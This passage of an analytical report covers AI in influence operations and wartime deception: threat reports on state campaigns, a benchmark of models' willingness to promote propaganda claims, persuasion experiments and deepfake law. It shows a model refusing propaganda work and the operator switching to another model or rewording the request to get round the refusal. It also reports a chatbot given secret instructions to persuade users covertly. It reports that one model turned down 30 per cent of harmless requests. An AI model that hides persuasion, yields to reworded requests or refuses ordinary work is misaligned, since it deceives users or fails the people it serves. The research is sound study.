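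Contractors have the most reason to cheat at the last stage, measurement. The operators of the Social Research Center used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. On the Malaysian platform, users could choose how many artificial views to send a target, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The same dashboard displayed the account's views and likes, so a client would have had trouble telling real interest from what the firm had manufactured. Russian officers who filmed flags in villages they had not taken had a similar incentive to report success.

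Exaggeration also affects outside investigators, because threat reports rely heavily on what operators tell their superiors. The Chinese police reports are more believable than most on this point because they admit failures. For example, according to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts within days.

### What has the American military asked for?

None of the covert operations in these threat reports was American. This is weak evidence that there were no American operations, since a military command can run models on its own systems, as the Chinese police reportedly do. The public information is mostly a list of things the US military would like to buy.

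In August 2025 The Intercept published details of a document listing technology that US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hopes to acquire within five to seven years. Besides deepfakes, the list includes a system of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would scan online discussion, answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to cite in friendly arguments. They would also look into the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit American messages, and write messages aimed at them. Planners would test campaigns on simulated individuals, and eventually on models of whole societies.

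The request covers most of the stages that companies have documented in foreign campaigns. Producing sources for one's own side to cite resembles what the Burke Institute did, though the document does not say the sources would be false or hide their origin. A SOCOM spokesman confirmed the command was pursuing AI for this work. He said people would oversee it and make the decisions, and that the operations did not target Americans. The Intercept did not identify a contract or a working system.

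RAND, a research organisation that often advises the Pentagon, published a study in 2025 on how the US military could acquire generative AI for influence activities. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that Chinese and Russian campaigns were already using AI on a large scale, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, doubts that using AI would help. In 2022 researchers exposed fake accounts run by US Central Command that had attracted little interest, and Brooking expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective". Planners who know little about a country may rely on a model whose output matches what they want to hear.

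Marcellino's argument depends on the foreign campaigns being effective, but most appear to reach few people, according to the companies' own figures. Even if they were effective, imitating them might not be the best response. Andrew Lohn, who used to work at the National Security Council, said he would not worry much if AI fooled foreign soldiers about the time and place of a raid. That would be military deception, but SOCOM's request also covers foreign civilians and critics of American messages.

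Official information about current operations is sparse. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) found that the command followed Pentagon policy when it planned, conducted and measured its psychological operations, though this does not mean that the operations were effective. The inspectors cited three series of messages and actions from the 2024 financial year as examples. The Pentagon blacked out the recommendations before releasing the evaluation in February 2026, and none of the legible text mentions AI.

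Staff shortages help to explain why AI appeals to the military. Reports by the inspector general in 2022 and 2023 found that understaffing had held back SOCOM's centre for online influence operations. Another in 2024 found that the Army was not recruiting, training or keeping enough PSYOP specialists to meet growing demand.

### Will the models do the work?

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would help spread claims from real state campaigns. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts specific claims, has an AI model rate the harm each would do if it were false and widely believed, and discards those that a fact-check finds true. Each week it samples 50 harmful claims and asks 17 models to promote each one, using four prompts. The simplest just asks for a social media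 post, while the most elaborate tells the model to act as a news influencer or campaigner.

Another AI model then judges the answers. A tested model fails if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it more harmful, and passes if it refuses or if it removes the claim or most of what makes it dangerous. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 92 per cent of the answers they checked. Quelle and colleagues also tested the models on harmless facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and on well-founded criticisms of China, to find out whether models that passed were just avoiding politics.

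| Model | State campaign claims promoted | Harmless claims promoted | Criticisms of China promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

The July 2026 results differ far more between companies than between large and small models. Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, promoted nearly every claim, and in 62 per cent of its answers it made the claim worse, for example by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this. Claude Haiku's low score comes partly from general caution, since it also failed to promote 30 per cent of the harmless claims. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3 avoided criticising China in particular. Across the models,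 asking plainly for a post worked more often than disguising the request.

The benchmark measures models' willingness, not their influence on readers. All its prompts are in English, although models tend to be less careful in other languages. Some of the claims cannot be verified, so a model may lose marks for repeating something that later proves true. The test leaves out claims from American, Israeli or Emirati campaigns, so it does not show whether models would treat those differently.

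A covert operator whose request Claude refuses can switch to another model, such as Ministral, whose smaller versions run on an ordinary laptop. The operator can also change the request. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have led the security forces to target them. The user then attributed the allegations to anonymous sources.

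## Do these operations change beliefs and decisions?

People who run influence campaigns like to report views because platforms count them, but a view means only that a post reached somebody's screen. Journalists and officials often confuse views with effects on what people believe, what they do (such as voting, giving money or leaving a town), or what commanders and governments decide. Those decisions are the hardest to study, although every military deception and many influence operations aim to influence one.

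A forged video can get many views and still have little effect on decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a video gets a million views in a war that concerns a country of 20 million adults. If each viewer watches it twice and half of the viewers live abroad, it has reached 250,000 adults in the country. If it changes the minds of one in 20 of them, national opinion moves by about 0.06 of a percentage point, which few governments would notice. But a forgery seen by only one person could still affect a military decision if that person commands an army.

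Most published figures measure only views. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, that one network of X accounts gained more than a billion views with AI content about the 2026 Iran war. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a series of AI impersonations of Prime Minister Keir Starmer announcing toilet fees or a tax on Christmas decorations, but its data cannot show whether they affected anyone's attitudes or behaviour. Whaley's counts of surprise attacks concern commanders' decisions, but they end decades before generative AI.

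### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential election. A polling firm questioned them in April and just before the vote, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed, and picked out those from Russian accounts that Twitter had identified.

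An estimated 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But 1 per cent of the survey respondents received 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

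Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' opinions on eight issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 measures they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. (A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a group to just above 58 per cent of it.)

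They estimated that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in voting for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. The upper end just exceeds Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin, but Hillary Clinton would also have needed to win states that she lost by more.

This study was observational, and the researchers knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. One per cent of 1,496 people is only about 15, so the results depend heavily on a few committed users. They provide little evidence about how the same volume of posts would have affected undecided voters, and none about Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

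### A propaganda site adopts AI

DC Weekly was a website with invented journalists, made to look like a small American news site. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant, and revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes alongside them.

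*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares 22,889 articles published on the site before and after the switch. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The earlier level comes from a busier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The range of subjects also widened. Other things, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

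Researchers had 880 American adults read DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), had reached a similar conclusion about propaganda written by a language model. AI let DC Weekly's operators produce more articles without making them less persuasive, but more articles do not necessarily bring more readers.

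The rewritten articles probably served mainly as background for a few invented stories, much as Sefton Delmer's radio stations broadcast honest news as "cover". One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress, who vote on aid to Ukraine. To show that the story changed a vote, somebody would have to find a legislator who would otherwise have voted for the aid, and those who repeated the story may already have opposed the aid.

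### Can AI persuade people in conversation?

Language models can also argue with people one at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

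| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but they still did not match it.

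The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also bad at telling when their partner was making things up, so a propagandist can lie and still be almost as persuasive.

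The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

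All these people had agreed to a conversation in which somebody might try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without their noticing. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. The voters used the service for four weeks before the eight-week test began. During the test, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

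Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point in the intended direction on a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. Covert persuasion had a small but probably real effect of 0.034 standard deviations on a more sensitive scale that combined three questions. A single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

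Part of the difference arose because the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had picked one connected to jobs and money and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never did.

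The rarity of the covert arguments only partly explains their small effect. Assignment to the covert group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who heard the argument because of the instructions, which is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

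Timing also matters, because people in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while the others might have heard the argument weeks before. Among those who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. That group was not random, but the larger figure fits the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If Velez and colleagues had waited several months to ask everyone, the 21 points would probably have shrunk a lot.

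### From a paid survey to a wartime feed

None of these experiments took place in a country at war, where there are reasons to expect smaller effects. A person scrolling through a feed may give a post two seconds instead of 14 minutes, and the next post may contradict it. Most people also have firmer loyalties in a war than opinions about basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because opinions on it should be easy to change.

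Other features of war could make a forgery more effective. An opinion about a policy rests on years of experience, but someone who hears that enemy troops have entered the next town may have no earlier belief about it and no way to check. It also matters less that a forgery's effect fades if the deceiver needs only a few minutes. Learning the truth minutes later did not help a trader who had already sold shares because of the false White House tweet in 2013. Researchers cannot ethically test this by sending false evacuation orders to randomly chosen civilians, so they have to study real incidents, which have no control group.

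Surveys are even less informative about military deception, because they measure the average response of hundreds or thousands of people, while a planner wants to know how one general and a small staff will react. A forger who can reach such people may not need good technology. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, recount how the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna held video calls in 2022 with someone who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Officials blamed a deepfake, but Twomey and colleagues think it more likely that the two pro-Kremlin comedians who claimed responsibility reused clips of an old interview or altered the lip movements. The mayors took the calls because they expected to speak to Klitschko, and grew suspicious only when the questions became strange.

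### Are the fears overstated?

Sceptics argue that propagandists already had plenty of material. AI makes it cheaper to produce, but its effects are limited more by demand, distribution and attention. People mostly look for material that suits what they already think, as the strong Republicans did in 2016. A false post also needs an account with followers, a sympathetic editor or a favourable algorithm before anyone sees it, and it then competes with hundreds of other posts for attention. If AI had tripled the number of Russian posts in the average feed in October 2016, their share of all posts from Russian accounts, news media and politicians would have risen from 3 per cent to about 8 per cent.

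The experiments support much of this. DC Weekly's output more than doubled, but its articles became no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues, who report some of the most alarming results on persuasion, note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Covert persuasion can also drive away users when a company tries it on them. In the study by Velez and colleagues, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

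Critics of the sceptics reply that small effects can still matter. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a one-point shift can decide a close election. But this is true of any campaign, including honest ones, and opponents who use the same tools may cancel some of the effect.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have done the most damage indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led some to doubt that the election was legitimate. If so, politicians and journalists who exaggerate a foreign campaign add to its effect. This is a reason both to take such campaigns seriously and to report their reach accurately.

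The campaigns that AI companies have uncovered raise a more serious objection. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion was weak because a general-purpose assistant cannot keep changing the subject to politics. Someone posing as an activist, as in the MEK-linked campaign, can keep talking about politics because his contacts expect it. Such a conversation could be as long as the open one in the experiment while hiding who was behind it. Nobody has measured how well this works, and the operator must still find each person and get a reply.

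Supply can also matter where people have little else to see or read, as during Iran's internet shutdown. The sceptics' case is strongest for mass opinion in countries with many competing news sources, where most of the studies took place. It is weaker for private conversations and for places where people cannot get other news.

### Doubt about genuine evidence

Forgeries may also do harm by making people disbelieve what is real. The best-known example is from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed out of public view for months, while his government gave vague accounts of his health. The government then released a video of his New Year's address, in which his face hardly moved and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a week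 after the address, soldiers announced on state radio that they were taking power, but loyal forces soon defeated them.

Writers often say that a false rumour about AI caused the coup. Matthew Fecteau, writing for the Modern War Institute, also says that forensic tests later confirmed the video was authentic. The evidence for both claims is weaker than these accounts suggest. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the forensics expert Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, a detection firm thought the video was not a deepfake, and neither could be certain. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, analysis has not shown that the video was a deepfake, and illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery are more likely explanations for Bongo's appearance.

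The soldiers did cite the address, saying it had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties, according to DW. But a genuine video of a man weakened by a stroke would have raised the same doubts, and the word "reinforced" suggests that the soldiers already had them. Although Gabon is a rare case in which people who took a drastic decision named a disputed video among their reasons, it does not show that the rumour about AI made any difference.

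The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what liars gain from such doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants either read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive. Some then read a reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

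Both versions of the lie raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when used against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. The lie failed against video in three of four tests. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

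Politicians who called a scandal story fake gained more support than those who stayed silent or apologized, and at least as much as those who issued an ordinary denial, so some of the benefit may come simply from denying the scandal. A fact-check could eliminate the gain. The replies did not generally reduce trust in the media. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments in 2021 and 2022, when realistic AI video was hard to make. Viewers who trusted video then may now be more willing to believe that a politician's enemies faked one.

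Twomey and colleagues studied this kind of doubt in 1,231 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Zelensky or Putin. Users wrongly called real material a deepfake 60 times and correctly identified a deepfake 11 times. In one genuine video, a compression fault made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone, and many users took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding. Another 85 tweets expressed general distrust of footage from the war.

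Every tweet in the collection contained the word "deepfake", so these counts cannot show how common such doubt was among Twitter users. They do show that people who suspected a deepfake were mostly doubting real videos. If Ukraine's advance warnings about a surrender deepfake also taught people to distrust real recordings, they did harm as well as good.

The problem was clearer in the 2026 war with Iran. In March a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that an AI double had replaced him. People who believed it pointed to a genuine video in which the light made part of his palm look like a sixth finger. One post about it had nearly five million views. Netanyahu then filmed himself in a coffee shop holding up both hands, but sceptics asked why his cup stayed full after he drank. One detection tool rated the coffee shop video, which was also real, "96.9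 percent AI-generated", though other tools gave different results.

Other users invented technical evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, by anlen and Alimardani (2026) of the human rights organisation WITNESS, examines the case of Erfan Kouchari, who photographed victims of an air strike in eastern Tehran on 1 March. Someone posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly proved his pictures were AI-generated. Experts who looked at the heatmaps thought the heatmaps were fabricated. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position, but that did little to stop the accusation. Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated agency, which many Iranians had good reason to distrust.

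Leaders can exploit this doubt without examining any particular picture. As Chopra reports, Donald Trump wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". He was right about the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, but his claim gave people a reason to dismiss genuine pictures of the naval base and radar that Iran had damaged.

### How much should a video change anyone's mind?

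Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how common forgeries weaken genuine footage. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an army has shelled a hospital. If it has, there is a 90 per cent chance that a video will appear. If it has not, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will forge one. When a video appears, the probability that the shelling happened is:

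(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.18 ÷ 0.188 = 96 per cent

Now suppose forgers are so active that a convincing video appears for 30 per cent of the attacks that never took place:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 43 per cent

The video may be genuine and identical in both cases, but in the second, a careful viewer should still think the hospital is more likely than not intact.

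Frequent forgeries also make it harder to settle disagreements with video. The table shows the same calculation for viewers who start with different opinions of the army.

| Belief before the video | After it, if forgeries appear 1% of the time | After it, if forgeries appear 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 14% |
| 20% | 96% | 43% |
| 60% | 99% | 82% |

When forgeries are rare, all three viewers end up fairly sure that the attack happened. When forgeries are common, the first viewer still thinks the attack almost certainly did not happen and the third thinks it probably did, though both have reasoned correctly.

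Doubt is a mistake only if viewers overestimate how common forgeries are. If the true rate is 1 per cent and they believe it is 30, they end up 43 per cent confident that the attack happened when they should be 96 per cent confident. An army that really did shell the hospital gains from this error and can encourage it by talking constantly about fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is not genuine even though it has passed a platform's check.

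More evidence helps if it is independent. With forgeries at 30 per cent, a second video from an unconnected witness raises the middle viewer's confidence from 43 per cent to 69, and a third raises it to 87. Three copies of one video leave it at 43. But a forger can invent several "witnesses", and their videos are then no more independent than copies.

### Could a forgery set off a nuclear crisis?

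A forged video is most dangerous when people already fear the event it shows. Suppose a government sees a video of a rival's missiles leaving their silos, and such a video would appear 90 per cent of the time after a real launch and 5 per cent of the time without one. If the government had put the chance of a launch that day at 1 per cent, which would be very high for peacetime, the video raises that estimate to 15 per cent. If it had put the chance at 20 per cent because the two countries were close to war, the video raises it to 82 per cent.

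But nuclear powers do not rely on social media to detect missiles. Suppose the government also has a warning satellite that misses 1 per cent of real launches and correctly shows nothing 99 per cent of the time when there is no launch. If the satellite shows nothing, the 82 per cent falls to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real system can fail in ways that nobody has estimated. Still, a forger who wanted to trigger a nuclear launch would have to deceive the sensors as well as the public, and synthetic media cannot deceive the sensors.

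Synthetic media is more likely to matter for questions that satellite images cannot settle, such as whether a general gave an order or who fired on a crowd. Brookings lists forged orders and confusion among troops as possible uses of deepfakes, but cautions that such attempts will often fail. A commander at the border who receives a false order to fire has fewer ways to check it than a president, and perhaps only minutes to do so. Forged images of a massacre could also push a government towards retaliation even if its own analysts doubted them, because voters and rival politicians would have seen them too.

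In December 2016, a fabricated article led Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, to threaten Israel. The article quoted an Israeli politician threatening to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Asif reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the quotation was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The two countries were not in a crisis, so Israel could treat his tweet as a blunder.

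Doubt about real messages could be as dangerous as belief in false ones. Fecteau imagines the Gabon affair in a nuclear-armed state, where rivals or generals might refuse to believe that the leader was alive and in command. The rumours about Netanyahu came close to that situation, since Israel was at war and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. They spread mainly among social media users, and there is no sign that any government acted on them. Governments had better evidence than the videos. The third video showed Netanyahu with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee. Suspicious viewers studied the shape of Netanyahu's ears, but the US government could ask Huckabee whether the two had met.

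## What do the laws of war and national rules allow?

The laws of war allow armies to deceive each other in most ways, including with forged orders and fictitious army units. They forbid deceptions that exploit the law's protections, such as a false surrender. International law is vaguer about deception in peacetime, and many of the firmest limits on misleading the public come from national laws and military regulations.

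### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, distinguishes lawful ruses from perfidy. A ruse misleads an adversary or induces him to act recklessly, but it breaks no rule of the law of armed conflict and does not invite him to trust in that law's protection. Examples include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Perfidy leads an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, such as by pretending to surrender, to be wounded, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral state.

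Soldiers hold their fire at a white flag because the law requires them to. If enemies use white flags to set ambushes, soldiers will start shooting at people who really want to surrender. Operation Fortitude carried no such risk, because the German generals who waited near Calais were relying on their spies, not on any legal protection.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists 175 current parties, including Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Protocol therefore did not bind any of these three states, the main belligerents in the 2026 war with Iran, as a treaty.

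Customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, fills part of the gap. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* gives four conditions for perfidy under customary law. The deception must concern a protection that the laws of war provide, it must invite the adversary to rely on that protection, the deceiver must intend to betray the adversary's trust, and death or injury must result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also count capture as a qualifying result, but the United States disagrees. The Case Matrix Network notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court also leaves out capture, and that there is no international case law on the crime.

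The customary ban on perfidy applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. It does not cover damage to property alone, so saboteurs who pose as medics to blow up an unmanned radar do not commit perfidy.

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the flag of truce, even if no one is hurt. Article 39 prohibits using an enemy's uniforms, flags or insignia during attacks, or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". Article 51 prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and Article 57 requires armies to take constant care to spare them.

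### A forged general and a false surrender

A deepfake of an enemy general ordering a retreat is almost certainly a lawful ruse, because the soldiers who obey it are trusting their own chain of command rather than a legal protection. Lisa Cohen, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*, notes that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding expert guide to the law on cyber operations, lists bogus orders attributed to the enemy's commander among permissible ruses.

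Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, takes the minority view that such a video could be perfidy if it sends troops to a place where the enemy kills or captures them. But many lawful ruses get people killed, and perfidy also requires that the victims relied on a legal protection. Akkuş applies this requirement to a different example, in which false broadcasts lure soldiers into an ambush in a village, and concludes that the broadcasts were probably a ruse because the soldiers had not relied on any such protection.

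The rule on uniforms in Article 39 provides a stronger objection to the retreat video, since the forged general would presumably appear in uniform and the forger would be using that uniform to favour a military operation. But the drafters had soldiers in disguise in mind, and it is unsettled whether a picture of a uniform counts. A cloned voice on the radio would not raise this question because it shows no uniform.

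The forged Zelensky video of 2022 told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Soldiers who obeyed would have expected the protection that the law gives to anyone who surrenders. If the Russians had taken them prisoner and treated them properly, nobody would have betrayed that trust. Shooting them after they surrendered would have been unlawful with or without a deepfake.

A false surrender used for an ambush is the clearest case of perfidy. Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett imagine one in the Lieber Institute's *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). The attackers forge a video in which the defenders' own defence chief announces that the attackers have agreed to surrender. The defenders stand down and let the attackers approach, and the attackers then open fire. As in the retreat video, the forgery shows a senior officer from the victims' own side, but here the victims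 hold their fire because the law forbids them to attack people who are surrendering. If the attackers only captured the defenders, the Protocol would still prohibit the trick, but the United States might not consider it perfidy.

### Ceasefires and the Red Cross

A forged ceasefire announcement is harder to classify, because the Protocol's examples mention surrender and the flag of truce but not ceasefires. The examples are not exhaustive, though, and an army that forges the announcement to kill soldiers who leave their trenches is exploiting their belief that the enemy may no longer lawfully shoot at them. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare already called it treacherous to broadcast to the enemy that an armistice had been agreed when it had not.

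A forged ceasefire announcement may not be perfidy if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result. If it persuades a garrison to relax while the enemy slips past, for example, the forgers gain a military advantage without causing the harm that the definition of perfidy requires. They also make the garrison less likely to believe the next ceasefire announcement, which may be real.

Cohen gives the example of a deepfake in which an ICRC representative invites both sides to peace talks. The side that made the video then attacks the other side's delegates on their way there. This is perfidy because the delegates travelled believing that the law protected them. Using the same video only to divert a supply convoy would probably not be perfidy, but displaying the emblem would still break Article 38. A phone call in the cloned voice of a Red Cross official displays no emblem, so its legality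 would depend more on what the forgers did next.

Software complicates the definition of perfidy, which depends on what an adversary believes. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe an example in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A convoy of unmanned vehicles transmits humanitarian identification codes, the enemy's AI classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. On a strict reading of Article 37, nobody has been led to believe anything. The three lawyers argue that the legal test should be whether the signal induced the system to give legal protection. Otherwise, armies whose software respects medical convoys would be the easiest to attack, and would have a reason to make that software less careful.

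This argument is persuasive for recognised medical signals, which Article 38 protects anyway. It is less certain when the attacker sends what looks like random noise and the enemy's software classifies it as a medical convoy. White, Kwik and Velenczei would also count this as perfidy if the attacker designed the noise for that purpose, but they acknowledge that perfidy then becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary electronic warfare.

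### Broadcasts that endanger civilians

Article 37 protects adversaries, so other rules have to cover a fake news broadcast that sends civilians towards danger, starting with the duty of constant care. Jensen and Crockett imagine a false surrender in which civilians leave their shelters to celebrate and are caught in the attack. The forgers may have breached this duty. Hitoshi Nasu, in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, describes it as an obligation of due diligence. Commanders must consider how an operation could harm civilians and reduce the harm where feasible, but the duty does not ban every operation that puts civilians at risk.

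Scholars disagree about whether the laws of war prohibit forgeries that cause only panic. Jensen and Crockett think that a video falsely announcing a nuclear or biological attack could break the rule against spreading terror. Cohen replies that the rule covers only acts or threats of violence. According to the Tallinn Manual, a tweet that falsely reports a deadly epidemic to cause panic is neither an attack nor a threat of one. On this reading, even a deepfake of a president planning a nuclear strike would be lawful if no injury was foreseeable. Cohen considers this a serious gap in the law.

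Sending people into danger is easier to condemn than frightening them, because the injury is foreseeable. The Tallinn Manual defines an attack by its consequences, so someone who publishes a fake video directing civilians into a minefield may be attacking them. Article 51 also restricts using the movements of civilians to shield or impede military operations. The British broadcasts of 1945 that sent Germans to supposedly safe zones would raise this problem today, especially if the planners had wanted refugees to block the roads.

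The fake accounts that urged people in Tehran to go to Evin Prison would be a test case for the laws of war if anyone proved that a government at war with Iran ran them. A lawyer would ask whether the operators knew the bombing had already ended when they made the appeal, and whether they had considered what the guards might do to a crowd at the gate.

### Outside armed conflict

The laws of war apply only once an armed conflict exists. Before then, the main limit is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another state on matters that the other state has the right to decide. Nasu explains that the principle does not cover most false information because persuading people is not coercion. The American campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines put people at risk, but it tried to influence individual Filipinos and did not force their government to adopt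 a policy. British and American officials have said that manipulating another country's electoral system or the result of an election would be prohibited intervention. Changing the vote count would fit that description more clearly than spreading a fake video of a candidate.

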